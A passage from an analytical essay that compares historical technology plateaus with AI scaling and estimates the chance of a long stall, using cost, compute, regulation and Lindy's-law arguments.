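| Site building | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Strict rules | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Lost skills | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Isolation | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

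Of the features tested, slow iteration is most closely associated with long plateaus and with permanent ones. Steep costs appear both in plateaus that lasted and in those that didn't, so they don't distinguish the two. A good substitute is associated with a long plateau but not with a permanent one. Petrol cars were as good a substitute for electric cars in 2011 as they had been for decades, but electric cars returned once their batteries improved.

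The results for length are weaker than they look, because six of the eight plateaus lasted at least 25 years and answering yes every time would get six right. The results also depend on which plateau represents land speed. Using the one that began in 1970, which lasted 27 years, would reduce slow iteration and substitutes to six correct each, while answering yes every time would get seven. Excluding masts and counting only buildings would also change the plateaus for height. The dates in the Progressive Policy Institute's *World's tallest buildings, 2600 BCE to present* include a gap of 41 years after the Empire State Building opened in 1931, but one of only 24 years after the Sears Tower in 1974.

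"Has not resumed" is also a provisional label. By 1995, the record for structure height had risen only slightly since 1963 and the land speed record only slightly since 1970, and hardly anyone was driving an electric car. Anyone scoring the cases that year would have put all three in the "has not resumed" group. Supersonic flight or crewed deep-space flight could leave that group within a decade.

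### How easily eight cases mislead

A feature that sorts seven of eight cases correctly looks impressive, but chance could produce the same result. Suppose the features were meaningless and each answer came from tossing a coin. Eight tosses can fall in 2⁸ = 256 equally likely patterns. One pattern matches all eight outcomes and eight others match exactly seven, so the chance of getting at least seven right is 9/256, or 3.5%. With eight features to try, the chance that at least one does so well is:

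1 − (1 − 9/256)⁸ = 25%

Testing every feature against both outcomes further raises the chance of a match by luck. Sixteen of the 256 possible patterns match at least seven cases on one outcome or the other, so the chance that at least one of eight features does so is 1 − (1 − 16/256)⁸, or 40%. The real chance is probably higher, because anyone choosing the questions today already knows how the cases turned out.

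Small changes in a feature's wording can also change the results. "One buyer" correctly sorts only five cases by whether progress resumed. Replacing it with "governments paid for most of the early development" would raise that to seven, because this is true of all four technologies in which progress has not resumed and, among the others, only of light intensity.

Isolation could do even better with hindsight. In each case where progress resumed, another industry had supplied part of the solution:

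- Mainframe computers let engineers test new skyscraper structures in the 1960s, Ahlfeldt and Barr explain.
- Physicists first stretched laser pulses with optical fibre. Mourou recounts that they later found a better stretcher in a device proposed for telecommunications.
- Craig Breedlove's record-breaking car used a surplus military jet engine.
- Lithium-ion batteries came from portable electronics.

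Asking whether another industry eventually solved the problem might therefore sort all eight cases correctly. But that is nearly the same as asking whether the plateau ended, and nobody could answer the question during a plateau.

Combining features makes a perfect fit easy to find. One combination correctly sorts all eight by whether progress resumed. Under it, progress does not resume if iteration is slow and either skills were lost or there were no strict rules. A technology with slow iteration that kept its skills would then recover only if governments restricted it, which makes no sense.

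### Larger studies of unit size

We can be more confident that slow iteration helps make a plateau last than the eight cases alone would justify, because larger studies indirectly support it. Those studies measure how quickly technologies spread or become cheaper, not how long they stall.

*Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) compared energy technologies by the size and cost of a single unit, from small appliances to power stations. Technologies with smaller, cheaper units usually took less time to grow from 1% to 50% of their market. They also had higher learning rates, fewer parts and shorter lives, which gave makers more chances to try improvements.

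But unit cost accounted for only 22% of the variation in how quickly technologies spread, and unit size for 33% of the variation in learning rates, so most of the differences came from other factors. Wilson and colleagues point out that their analysis did not allow for profitability, for example. Cars, an outlier, spread slowly despite their small size, partly because they needed new roads.

Making large units even larger can also lower costs. Wilson and colleagues cite an estimate that bigger plants accounted for almost three-quarters of the fall in the cost of American coal power between 1908 and 1970. They therefore also calculated learning rates based on the number of units made, after removing the effect of changes in unit size, and found that smaller technologies still had higher learning rates.

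*Evaluating the Role of Unit Size in Learning-by-Doing of Energy Technologies* (Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan, 2020) found a similar pattern among 41 technologies. The learning rate was about 1.5 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in unit size. A large reactor produces about a hundred million times as much power as a phone battery, so on this trend its learning rate would be about 12 points lower. Even a 6-point difference adds up. If two technologies start at the same cost, one with a learning rate of 11% and the other with a rate of 17%, the first will be about four times as expensive as the second after twenty doublings of production.

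Unit size again explained only 22% of the variation. Eight of the ten technologies with the highest learning rates were products that use energy, such as appliances, which may have become cheaper for reasons unrelated to their size. Sweerts and colleagues also warned that researchers calculate learning rates in different ways, which makes the rates hard to compare. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, concludes that several ways of modelling learning may be defensible even for a single technology.

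Lithium-ion batteries for electronics had a learning rate of 30%, higher than the 23% for solar panels. Makers of electric cars benefited from years of rapid learning on small batteries before they had to make large ones.

### Complexity and customisation

Size may matter mostly because large machines tend to be complicated. Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, reviewed published learning rates and attributed the differences to how complex a design is and how much builders have to adapt it to each place or customer. They covered 12 technologies, according to IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020).

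Complexity here depends on how parts affect each other as well as how many there are. Schmidt suggested, in an interview with Roberts (*Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*), asking whether a change to one part forces changes to others. A phone can take a bigger battery of the same voltage without a redesign, but longer blades can overload the rest of a wind turbine. Engineers often can't predict such effects in a complex plant, so they have to build it to find out. If it disappoints, they may wait years to try a correction in the next plant.

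Solar panels are simple and look the same everywhere, while nuclear plants are complex and need adapting to local sites and rules. Wind turbines and cars fall in between. A technology's place in this range can change. Wind turbine makers once designed machines for local conditions but later settled on standard models with small variations.

Schmidt's later work with Malhotra suggested that even a simple product needs some complexity in its manufacturing to achieve a high learning rate, because each step in the factory is something to improve. A stone axe, for example, takes so few steps to make that there is little to improve.

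Complexity fits the unresumed cases better than site building does. Concorde and the Saturn V were extremely complex, but factories built them to standard designs. This is consistent with the scores for site building, which separate the two groups poorly.

Malhotra and Schmidt acknowledged that researchers still need a systematic, repeatable way to score technologies on both features. Until they have one, people who know that solar became cheap and nuclear did not may rate solar as simpler for that reason. Research on this question also keeps using the same few technologies. The Environmental Defense Fund cites work at MIT on solar panels, lithium-ion batteries and fission as evidence that simple designs advance quickly, but all three were already standard examples. Because the studies share examples, their agreement about solar and nuclear power is weaker evidence than it would be if each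 had tested different technologies.

### Cost overruns on 11,011 projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer at Oxford, makes a similar argument about large construction projects in *Four Ways to Scale Up* (2021). He contrasts modular projects, which repeat a standard unit, with bespoke ones, which builders design for a single place. Builders of modular projects can use what they learned from one unit on the next, whereas a bespoke project has to work the first time. He first saw this in Nepal, where he helped plan a programme that built 20,000 schools and classrooms from a few standard designs and finished years early.

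Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, tested the idea on 11,011 projects of 23 types. They compared actual costs, adjusted for inflation, with estimates made when the owners decided to build. These are six of the types:

| Project type | Number of projects | Average overrun | Share that overran by more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
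| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Buildings | 186 | 58% | 28% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 42% |
| Information technology (IT) | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |

The four types classed as modular (solar power, wind power, electricity transmission and pipelines) overran by 12% on average, and the other 19 types by 54%.

The comparison is seriously flawed because Flyvbjerg and colleagues ranked all 23 types before classing four as modular, and those four had the lowest overruns. The researchers had no accepted way to measure modularity, so a reader can't tell how far the ranking influenced the choice. In addition, more than two-thirds of the modular projects were pipelines.

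IT projects make up just over half of the other side of the comparison and raise its average overrun from about 33% to 54%. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also report that extreme overruns outside the modular group are so large that their theoretical average is infinite. But *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, which uses the same 23 project types, finds that this is true only of IT.

IT also shows why cost overruns are a poor guide to plateaus. IT projects overrun badly, even though programmers can revise software every day and computing has advanced faster than almost anything else. An overrun is the amount by which a project's cost exceeds its forecast, so it does not show whether the technology is improving, or even whether it is expensive.

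A separate dataset supports the ranking of energy projects. Hurley reports on a Boston University study of 662 projects in 83 countries. Nuclear plants overran by an average of 102.5%, while solar and transmission projects performed best. The risk of an overrun was significantly higher for projects above 1,561 megawatts.

Researchers disagree more about why costs overrun. Flyvbjerg blames optimism and deliberate underestimates, and he and two co-authors argued this for transport projects in a 2002 study. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) attacked that study's methods and conclusions in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*. Overruns can also occur when forecasters are honest and unbiased, because some estimates will be too low by chance and owners are more likely to approve projects that look cheap. This does not explain why nuclear plants overrun so much more than solar farms, unless nuclear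 costs are also harder to estimate.

Together, the studies moderately support the idea that small, repeatable units improve faster. They give much less support to any particular threshold, such as the five years used here to define slow iteration.

### What starts a plateau and what prolongs it

Progress can stay stalled for a different reason than the one that first stopped it. Weak demand probably started the slump in reactor construction, for example, but the slump continued even as world electricity use grew.

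Steep costs and the loss of a single buyer mainly explain why plateaus start rather than how long they last. Rising costs eventually halt progress in many technologies, but they don't determine how soon someone will find a cheaper method. The US government stopped the Moon flights quickly by withdrawing its money, but that alone does not explain a gap of 53 years, during which three presidents proposed going back.

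Substitutes and strict rules can start a plateau and also make it last. Petrol cars took most of electric cars' customers and kept them for nearly a century. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists nuclear power as a technology that some countries resisted even though it could have been worth billions of dollars and saved thousands of lives a year. It attributes this resistance to political decisions, accidents and local opposition that grew into national movements. The list only includes technologies that people seem to have held back, so it can't show how often restrictions last.

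Slow iteration mostly prolongs plateaus. It did not prevent progress in fusion, where the tokamak record rose about 40,000-fold as the machines grew. But once progress stops, slow iteration limits the number of attempts to restart it. In 25 years, a team that needs ten years for each machine can finish two, while a team that needs two years can finish twelve. If each machine had a 10% chance of ending the plateau, the slower team would have a 19% chance of ending it and the faster team 72%.

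Lost skills also prolong a plateau, but they are partly a result of it. The longer production is stopped, the more people retire and the more suppliers close. Lost skills are therefore less useful for forecasting than their score suggests, because at the start of a plateau nobody can know whether the skills will be lost. A forecaster can ask instead whether related work will keep them in use.

Skyscraper builders had such work, because they kept putting up shorter towers during the forty or so years when no American building beat the Empire State Building. Their methods improved, and Slate Star Codex's *No Skyscraper Stagnation* (2014) argues that the country never lost its ability to build tall. Ahlfeldt and Barr estimate from land prices and building heights in New York and Chicago that the cost of building tall has fallen by about 2% a year over the long run. At that rate, the cost would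 have dropped by 60% during the 46 years when the record for structure height barely moved. When a developer in Dubai wanted a landmark, builders passed the 1963 record by almost a third.

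## Scoring AI on these features

AI has not stalled, so the scores below describe it as of December 2026, as if a stall began then. As before, a yes should make a long stall more likely, and an asterisk marks a disputed score.

### Steep cost

Under the scaling laws, each equal percentage cut in a model's prediction error takes more compute than the last, and spending has risen accordingly. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That is about ninety times the 2023 rate, although this spending also covers serving customers.

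The answer reverses if gains are measured in hours of METR's time horizon. In late 2026 the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, while Anthropic's compute spending was growing about fourfold a year, so each extra hour cost less than the one before. But if a gain means a doubling of the horizon, the year contained 3.3 gains, and each multiplied spending by 4^(1/3.3), or about 1.5. AI scores a qualified yes. This score matters little, because all four technologies that recovered also had steep costs.

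Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who used to lead the AI company Cohere's research lab, believes that extra compute improves AI less than it used to. Hooker (2024) asked whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, and argued in a later paper, *On the slow death of scaling*, that it is not. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, repeats two of her examples. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters.

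These comparisons exaggerate the case against compute, because small models can train for longer. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion, so Llama-3 8B used about a fifth of Falcon's compute although it was 22 times smaller. Better data and methods made up the rest of the difference, and they improve large models too. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 outperformed the 8B version.

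Hooker's stronger argument, as Dubach reports it, is that scaling laws reliably forecast how well a model predicts text but not how useful it will be. OpenAI's 2026 measurements can't be used to answer that objection, because they also score text prediction, but the time horizons can, at least for programming.

### Limits on chips, power and data

In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* judged that compute, investment, data and energy use could all keep growing exponentially until 2030. It named a change in investors' mood, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for an earlier slowdown.

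The leading companies also can't outgrow the world's supply of AI compute indefinitely. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20% of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). They could grow faster than the total by taking a larger share, but if their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, a share of 20% becomes about 80% within five years. After that, continuing to quadruple would mean more than doubling the world's spending on AI chips and data centres every year. Only an economic boom caused by AI could pay for even a doubling each year, which would take spending from $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030, almost 8% of today's world output.

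This would slow scaling without stopping it. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall", because companies would still be adding chips and the chips would still be improving. If the world's stock of AI compute has been growing 2.5-fold a year, about 60% of it is less than a year old. If spending then stayed flat and each dollar bought 30% more compute every year, roughly the historical rate, the stock would still quadruple in three years, before subtracting retired chips.

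Supply is now the tighter constraint. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing roughly tenfold a year while the capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold, though its demand figures are very uncertain. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that total spending keeps rising even as compute gets cheaper, because people use much more of it.

Analysts disagree about power. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, AI data centres could draw about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, as much as New York State uses at its peak, and the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that all data centres would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030. The agency expects slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment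 to limit growth, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

Epoch AI considers power less of a bottleneck than most people think, and costs are one reason to agree. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip but only $0.9 billion a year to operate, including electricity, so its owner can afford to outbid most other users for power. But paying more can't always shorten the wait for a grid connection.

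Training text may run out sooner than power. An online comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, suggests that text is already becoming scarce for models trained with 2026 levels of compute and will probably be very short by 2028 to 2030. The comment also estimates that compute for leading models will grow 200- to 400-fold by 2031, or perhaps a third of that if an investment bubble bursts. This is one person's estimate, but Stanford's expert panel also expects a data shortage. Training on problems with checkable answers partly avoids the shortage, since developers can generate more problems.

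### Revenue, losses and debt

Investors could stop funding AI scaling before it reaches any physical limit. OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026) relays a report that the company's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly changed in two months.

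Anthropic's sales grew much faster in early 2026. In December 2025, the company expected to lose $5.2 billion that year on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to Epoch AI. By May 2026 its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, roughly five times the level of about $9 billion at which it ended 2025.

Lenders have bet on such growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion. About $34.5 billion of it pays for Google's AI chips and $15.2 billion for five data centres. A separate company borrows the money to buy the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5% interest compared with 5.75% on most of the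 protected debt.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The Information argues instead that capital is a tighter bottleneck than compute, and cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion. Both could be right at different times. Lenders are willing now, but investors took only 13% of the chip debt without Broadcom's support, and Broadcom's own sales depend on AI. The large cloud companies also have less spare cash than before. In June, Epoch AI projected that their capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

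A company in financial trouble would probably cut training first. Serving existing models can be profitable even when the company loses money overall, so the company could move chips from research to serving customers. That would keep it in business and start a scaling stall.

### Whether cheaper models could replace better ones

Most air travellers preferred a cheap subsonic seat to a fast, expensive one. AI users may likewise decide that existing models are good enough. According to Epoch AI, the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. An expert in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains that ChatGPT by default chooses a model to suit each question, and that Anthropic has made a smaller model its default. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) considered language models already good enough for many valuable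 kinds of office work and found another big step hard to imagine.

Customers who spend a lot still want the best models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which come from Chinese companies, are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Yet China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Revenue understates how widely people use open models, because they are cheap or free, but revenue funds the next model. Programmers are especially willing to spend. Some engineers at Apple can reportedly use up to $300 of tokens a day.

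Most customers probably have a good substitute, because they ask chatbots for things that today's models do well, but most of the spending comes from customers who don't have one. Spending is the better guide for AI, so the score is a qualified no.

A stall could change this answer. Concorde stayed faster than its cheaper rivals, but if the best closed models stopped improving, open-weight models might catch up within months. The leading companies would then struggle to charge more than their competitors and would have less money to restart progress.

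### One buyer

AI has many paying customers, including individual subscribers, software companies and governments. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. No single customer could end the industry the way the US government ended the Moon flights.

But five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Their shareholders watch the same results, so the five could lose confidence together. Still, the score is no, because each has its own reasons for buying chips, and one that bought fewer would risk losing business to the others.

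### Slow iteration

Developers release new models every few months. Anthropic, for example, released versions 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5 of its Opus model between January and October 2026. Nvidia introduces a new generation of chips every year or two. Both intervals are far shorter than the five years that define slow iteration.

The case for yes is that further progress may depend on constructing buildings rather than developing models. If each real advance needs ten times as much compute, developers can't test the next one until someone has built a data centre for it. xAI built its Colossus cluster in 122 days, but one to two years is more typical, according to Epoch AI. Very large data centres take one to three years, and Meta's Hyperion will take four or five. New power plants and grid connections can take even longer.

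Even so, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes just under two years. In the meantime, developers can test many ideas on small models, whereas fusion researchers could not learn everything they needed from small tokamaks. AI therefore scores no on this feature.

### AI's contribution to its own research

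AI can also speed up the search for better methods. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed about 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Some researchers used up to $23,000 of AI a day, so a collapse in funding would also reduce this help.

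*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments. The model proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one for models and humans, runs the experiments on one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits on eight AI research tasks, with at least two experts per task. The best human attempt at each task is the baseline, and a model that matches that attempt's final score in half the chip time has a compute multiplier of 2.

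The best model, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' multiplier had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. These models now reach an expert's result much sooner, but their final scores doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

If the multiplier applied to all AI research, ten years of expert experiments on fixed hardware would take a little over four. That is probably too optimistic, because Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results, and they gave each model its problem. Ending a plateau may depend more on deciding which problem to work on. Lambert accepts that AI is improving AI but does not expect a sudden takeoff, and Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*,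 is also sceptical. But ending a stall requires much less than a takeoff. Even modest help from AI would allow more attempts per year, an advantage that neither Concorde's designers nor reactor builders could get from their own products.

### Site building

Factories make the most expensive parts of an AI system, the servers, which account for about 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt data centre. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI. Builders adapt the rest of the data centre, including the building, cooling and power connection, to the site.

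The supply of a mass-produced part can also be slow to expand. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, makes up 63% of their component costs, and memory makers need years to build a new factory. But AI still scores "no" on this feature, because once the factory is running, every chip uses the same design and makers get the repeated practice that reactor builders lack.

### Heninger's argument about regulation

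Jeffrey Heninger, who compiled the list of eighteen plateaus, thinks regulation could halt AI for decades. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, he argues that ordinary institutions have already stopped other technologies, in reply to some opponents of a long pause who say it would require a worldwide police state. No reactor started in the United States after 1978 opened until 2023, because regulators kept adding rules until new plants were uneconomical. The rest of the economy kept growing, although someone who learned of this gap in 1978 might have expected a war or an economic collapse.

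Heninger then explains why research might not move abroad. Most innovation in an industry happens in a few cities that took a long time to develop, and a country that ignores international rules rarely attracts such a cluster. Stopping people from inventing something is also easier than stopping them from copying it. His examples are human genetic modification, which one researcher in China carried out before the authorities arrested him, and research on artificially cooling the planet, which opposition has mostly prevented without any law against it.

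Some features of AI make it easier to regulate. A handful of companies control several stages of chip production, and training a leading model takes expensive equipment that is easy to track. Training methods might eventually improve enough to produce a powerful model on ordinary computers, but Heninger expects progress on them to slow greatly during a long pause, as money and talent leave the field.

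Heninger chose examples of successful restraint, and he acknowledges that most technologies never face a ban and that the successful bans took a concerted effort. Bans fail more often when a few people can break them cheaply and in secret. Training a leading AI model is hard to hide, but copying a finished one is easy. Regulation also doesn't explain the whole nuclear slump, since France's nuclear costs rose under stable rules.

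The main reply to Heninger is that AI repays investment sooner. A company can train and sell a model within a year, while a reactor may take ten years to build, so a government that blocks AI gives up benefits its voters can already see. Heninger answers that officials hear similar promises about many technologies and can't tell which will come true. That answer is weaker now than in 2023, when he wrote it, because AI companies have tens of billions of dollars in revenue. But OpenAI still loses more than it takes in, so AI has brought in money quickly but has not yet repaid its investors.

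### Rules and opposition in 2026

The US government's actions in June 2026 tested Heninger's claim. An executive order set up an arrangement, in theory voluntary, for companies to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

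Heninger was right that a government could restrict AI quickly with powers it already had. But Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, after 19 days, and both companies have since released better ones. The June controls have so far delayed models by weeks, though they could be the start of something like nuclear regulation, which became crippling only after years of added rules.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). Congress has not passed it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also called for limits, including a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety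 rules, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

Local opposition to data centres resembles the nuclear case more closely, because the neighbours bear the burdens while customers elsewhere benefit. In *14 Ways of Looking at AI*, the former congressman Brad Carson says polls show 70 to 90% of Americans are sceptical of AI and want heavy regulation. He leads a group that campaigns for such rules, but his political point is reasonable. People resisted power plants that would light their own homes, and they may resist data centres even harder if they expect AI to take their jobs. Some places have imposed moratoria on new data centres, and opponents of the moratoria have sued to overturn them.

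A developer who meets local resistance can usually build somewhere else. A US ban would be much harder to avoid, since the country had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Chinese developers could continue, but with less compute. This supports Heninger's view that one country's rules could slow a whole industry.

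Governments have restricted AI, so the score is yes. It has an asterisk because the rules have caused little delay so far, and governments adopted them mostly out of fear of misuse, not in response to harm already done.

### What would survive a funding collapse

Related work would probably keep many AI skills in use during a stall, so AI is in a much better position than Moon flight was after Apollo. An engineer in the 1980s could read the Saturn V's plans but could not get a working rocket. AI researchers have published the basic methods, and anyone with suitable hardware can run and study an open-weight model.

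Most of the chips would also survive, and at recent growth rates more than half would be less than a year old. Others would be ready to take them over. If Anthropic stopped paying for its leased chips, for example, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange their sale, because the chips are the lenders' collateral. Universities and new companies might then get compute cheaply. This advantage would fade over perhaps five to ten years as the chips wore out and became outdated.

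The leading companies' unpublished knowledge would be harder to keep. Training a very large model involves many small decisions that engineers learn by experience, much as the Saturn V's welders did. Teams would scatter, and some engineers would leave the field. But as long as companies kept selling existing models, they would need many of the same engineers to run and adapt them, so AI scores no on this feature.

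Published methods don't guarantee a quick recovery, though, as the four decades that neural networks took show.

### Isolation

Other industries also work on the technologies that limit AI. Phones, games and scientific computing need better chips and memory, and power companies are improving generators and batteries for many other customers. Even for AI chips, much of the demand comes from outside the leading developers. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Meta used roughly half of its chips to rank posts and advertisements.

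But other buyers could not pay for the same pace of improvement, so chips would probably improve more slowly after a collapse, which did not happen in the AI winters. The score is a qualified no.

### The scores

| Feature | AI's score | Best case for yes | Best case for no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep cost | Yes* | Each equal cut in error multiplies compute by the same factor | Time horizons are growing faster than spending |
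| Substitute | No* | Existing models satisfy most users | The biggest spenders pay for the best models |
| One buyer | No | Five companies hold 71% of AI compute | They compete, and their customers are varied |
| Slow iteration | No | The largest data centres can take four or five years | New models appear every few months |
| Site building | No | Buildings and grid connections differ by site | Factories make the servers, the largest cost |
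| Strict rules | Yes* | The US government forced the withdrawal of two models | The models returned after 19 days |
| Lost skills | No | Leading companies keep much of their knowledge secret | Methods, open models and chips would remain |
| Isolation | No* | Other buyers could not fund the same pace of chip improvement | Many industries need better chips and power |

Slow iteration matters most, because it best separated long stalls from short ones in the earlier cases and larger studies of unit size support it. AI's score on it is also one of the clearest. Substitutes matter next most, because they were common in plateaus that lasted 25 years or more, and AI's score on them could change soon after a stall began. Strict rules were poor at separating the earlier cases, but a national ban could stop large training runs however quickly developers could iterate.

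AI scores the same as light intensity and land speed on seven of the eight features, all except strict rules. Those two plateaus lasted 19 and 24 years.

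## Turning the comparison into a probability

The chance of a long stall depends on how likely AI scaling is to stall and how long a stall would last. The age of the scaling trend gives some evidence about when it might end. But no scaling stall has happened yet, so evidence about how long one would last has to come from other cases.

### Lindy's law

Lindy's law is the rule of thumb that something of unknown cause will probably last about as long again as it already has. Scott Alexander applied it to AI in May 2026 in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He offered it as a default for people who distrust detailed models of AI progress. He dated the scaling era from 2019, making the trend seven years old, and estimated a 22% chance that it would end within two more years.

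One way to derive this figure is to assume that today is a random moment in the trend's life. If the trend lasts T years in total, 7/T of its life has passed, and that fraction is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within two years if T is less than 9, which means that more than 7/9 of its life has passed. The chance of that is 2/9, or 22%. For a trend of age a, the chance of ending within x years is:

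x/(a + x)

The astrophysicist Richard Gott reasoned this way when he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, eight years after it went up. He estimated an even chance that he was visiting during the middle half of its life, and so an even chance that it would stand for between 2.7 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2023) recounts the story in *The Lindy Effect*.

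Ord shows that much the same formula applies when a trend has the same chance of ending every year but that chance is unknown. Each year the trend survives makes a high risk less plausible, so a forecaster should expect it to last longer, even though the actual risk has not changed. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a version with balls drawn from an urn. After n white balls in a row, the chance that the next is black is 1/(n + 2). If seven years of scaling count as seven white balls, and a black ball means the trend ends, the chance that it ends within the next two years is 1 − (8/9 × 9/10), or 20%.

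### How far to trust the 22%

The result depends heavily, and equally, on the starting date and on whether "about as long again" means the median remaining life or the mean. Lindy's law does not specify either. Ord shows that the median and mean versions are incompatible. If the median equals the age, a, the chance of surviving x more years is a/(a + x). If the mean equals the age, the chance is the square of that. Alexander states the law as an average but calculates with the median version.

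| Version of the law | Start of the trend | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2012, when neural networks began to dominate AI | 13% |
| Median | 2019, Alexander's date | 22% |
| Mean | 2019 | 40% |
| Median | 2024, when developers began training models to reason | 50% |

A trend can also end by speeding up. Alexander uses the law to predict when a trend will change shape, and AI's trend has already sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, calculated that the length of tasks AI could do was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Some of the 22% therefore covers further acceleration, so the probability of a stall is lower than 22%.

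The physicist Carlton Caves has a more basic objection. In 1999 he listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department and picked the six that were over ten years old. Gott's rule gave each an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each dog that it would die before then, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined. Caves (2008) reports in *Predicting future duration from present age* that he would have won all six bets.

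The random-moment assumption holds for dogs as a group, since about half of them are in the first half of their lives. But once someone knows a particular dog's age, the useful evidence for estimating its remaining life is how long dogs usually live. Caves concluded that Gott's rule suits only things with "no identifiable time scales".

Several mechanisms could slow AI scaling. Large data centres take one to five years to build, and electricity may start to limit training runs in about 2030. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning (training by reward) would account for a sizeable share of computing costs and developers could no longer expand it much faster than their total spending. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, but it may still slow later for the same reason.

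Ord also finds that Lindy's law holds when risk rises steadily with age but fails when it rises exponentially, as the risk of death does in old people. Spending on AI has grown exponentially, so the risk of running out of money or power could too. The law is a reasonable starting point if we know only the trend's age, but we should adjust the estimate if we know more.

### A forecast of levelling off

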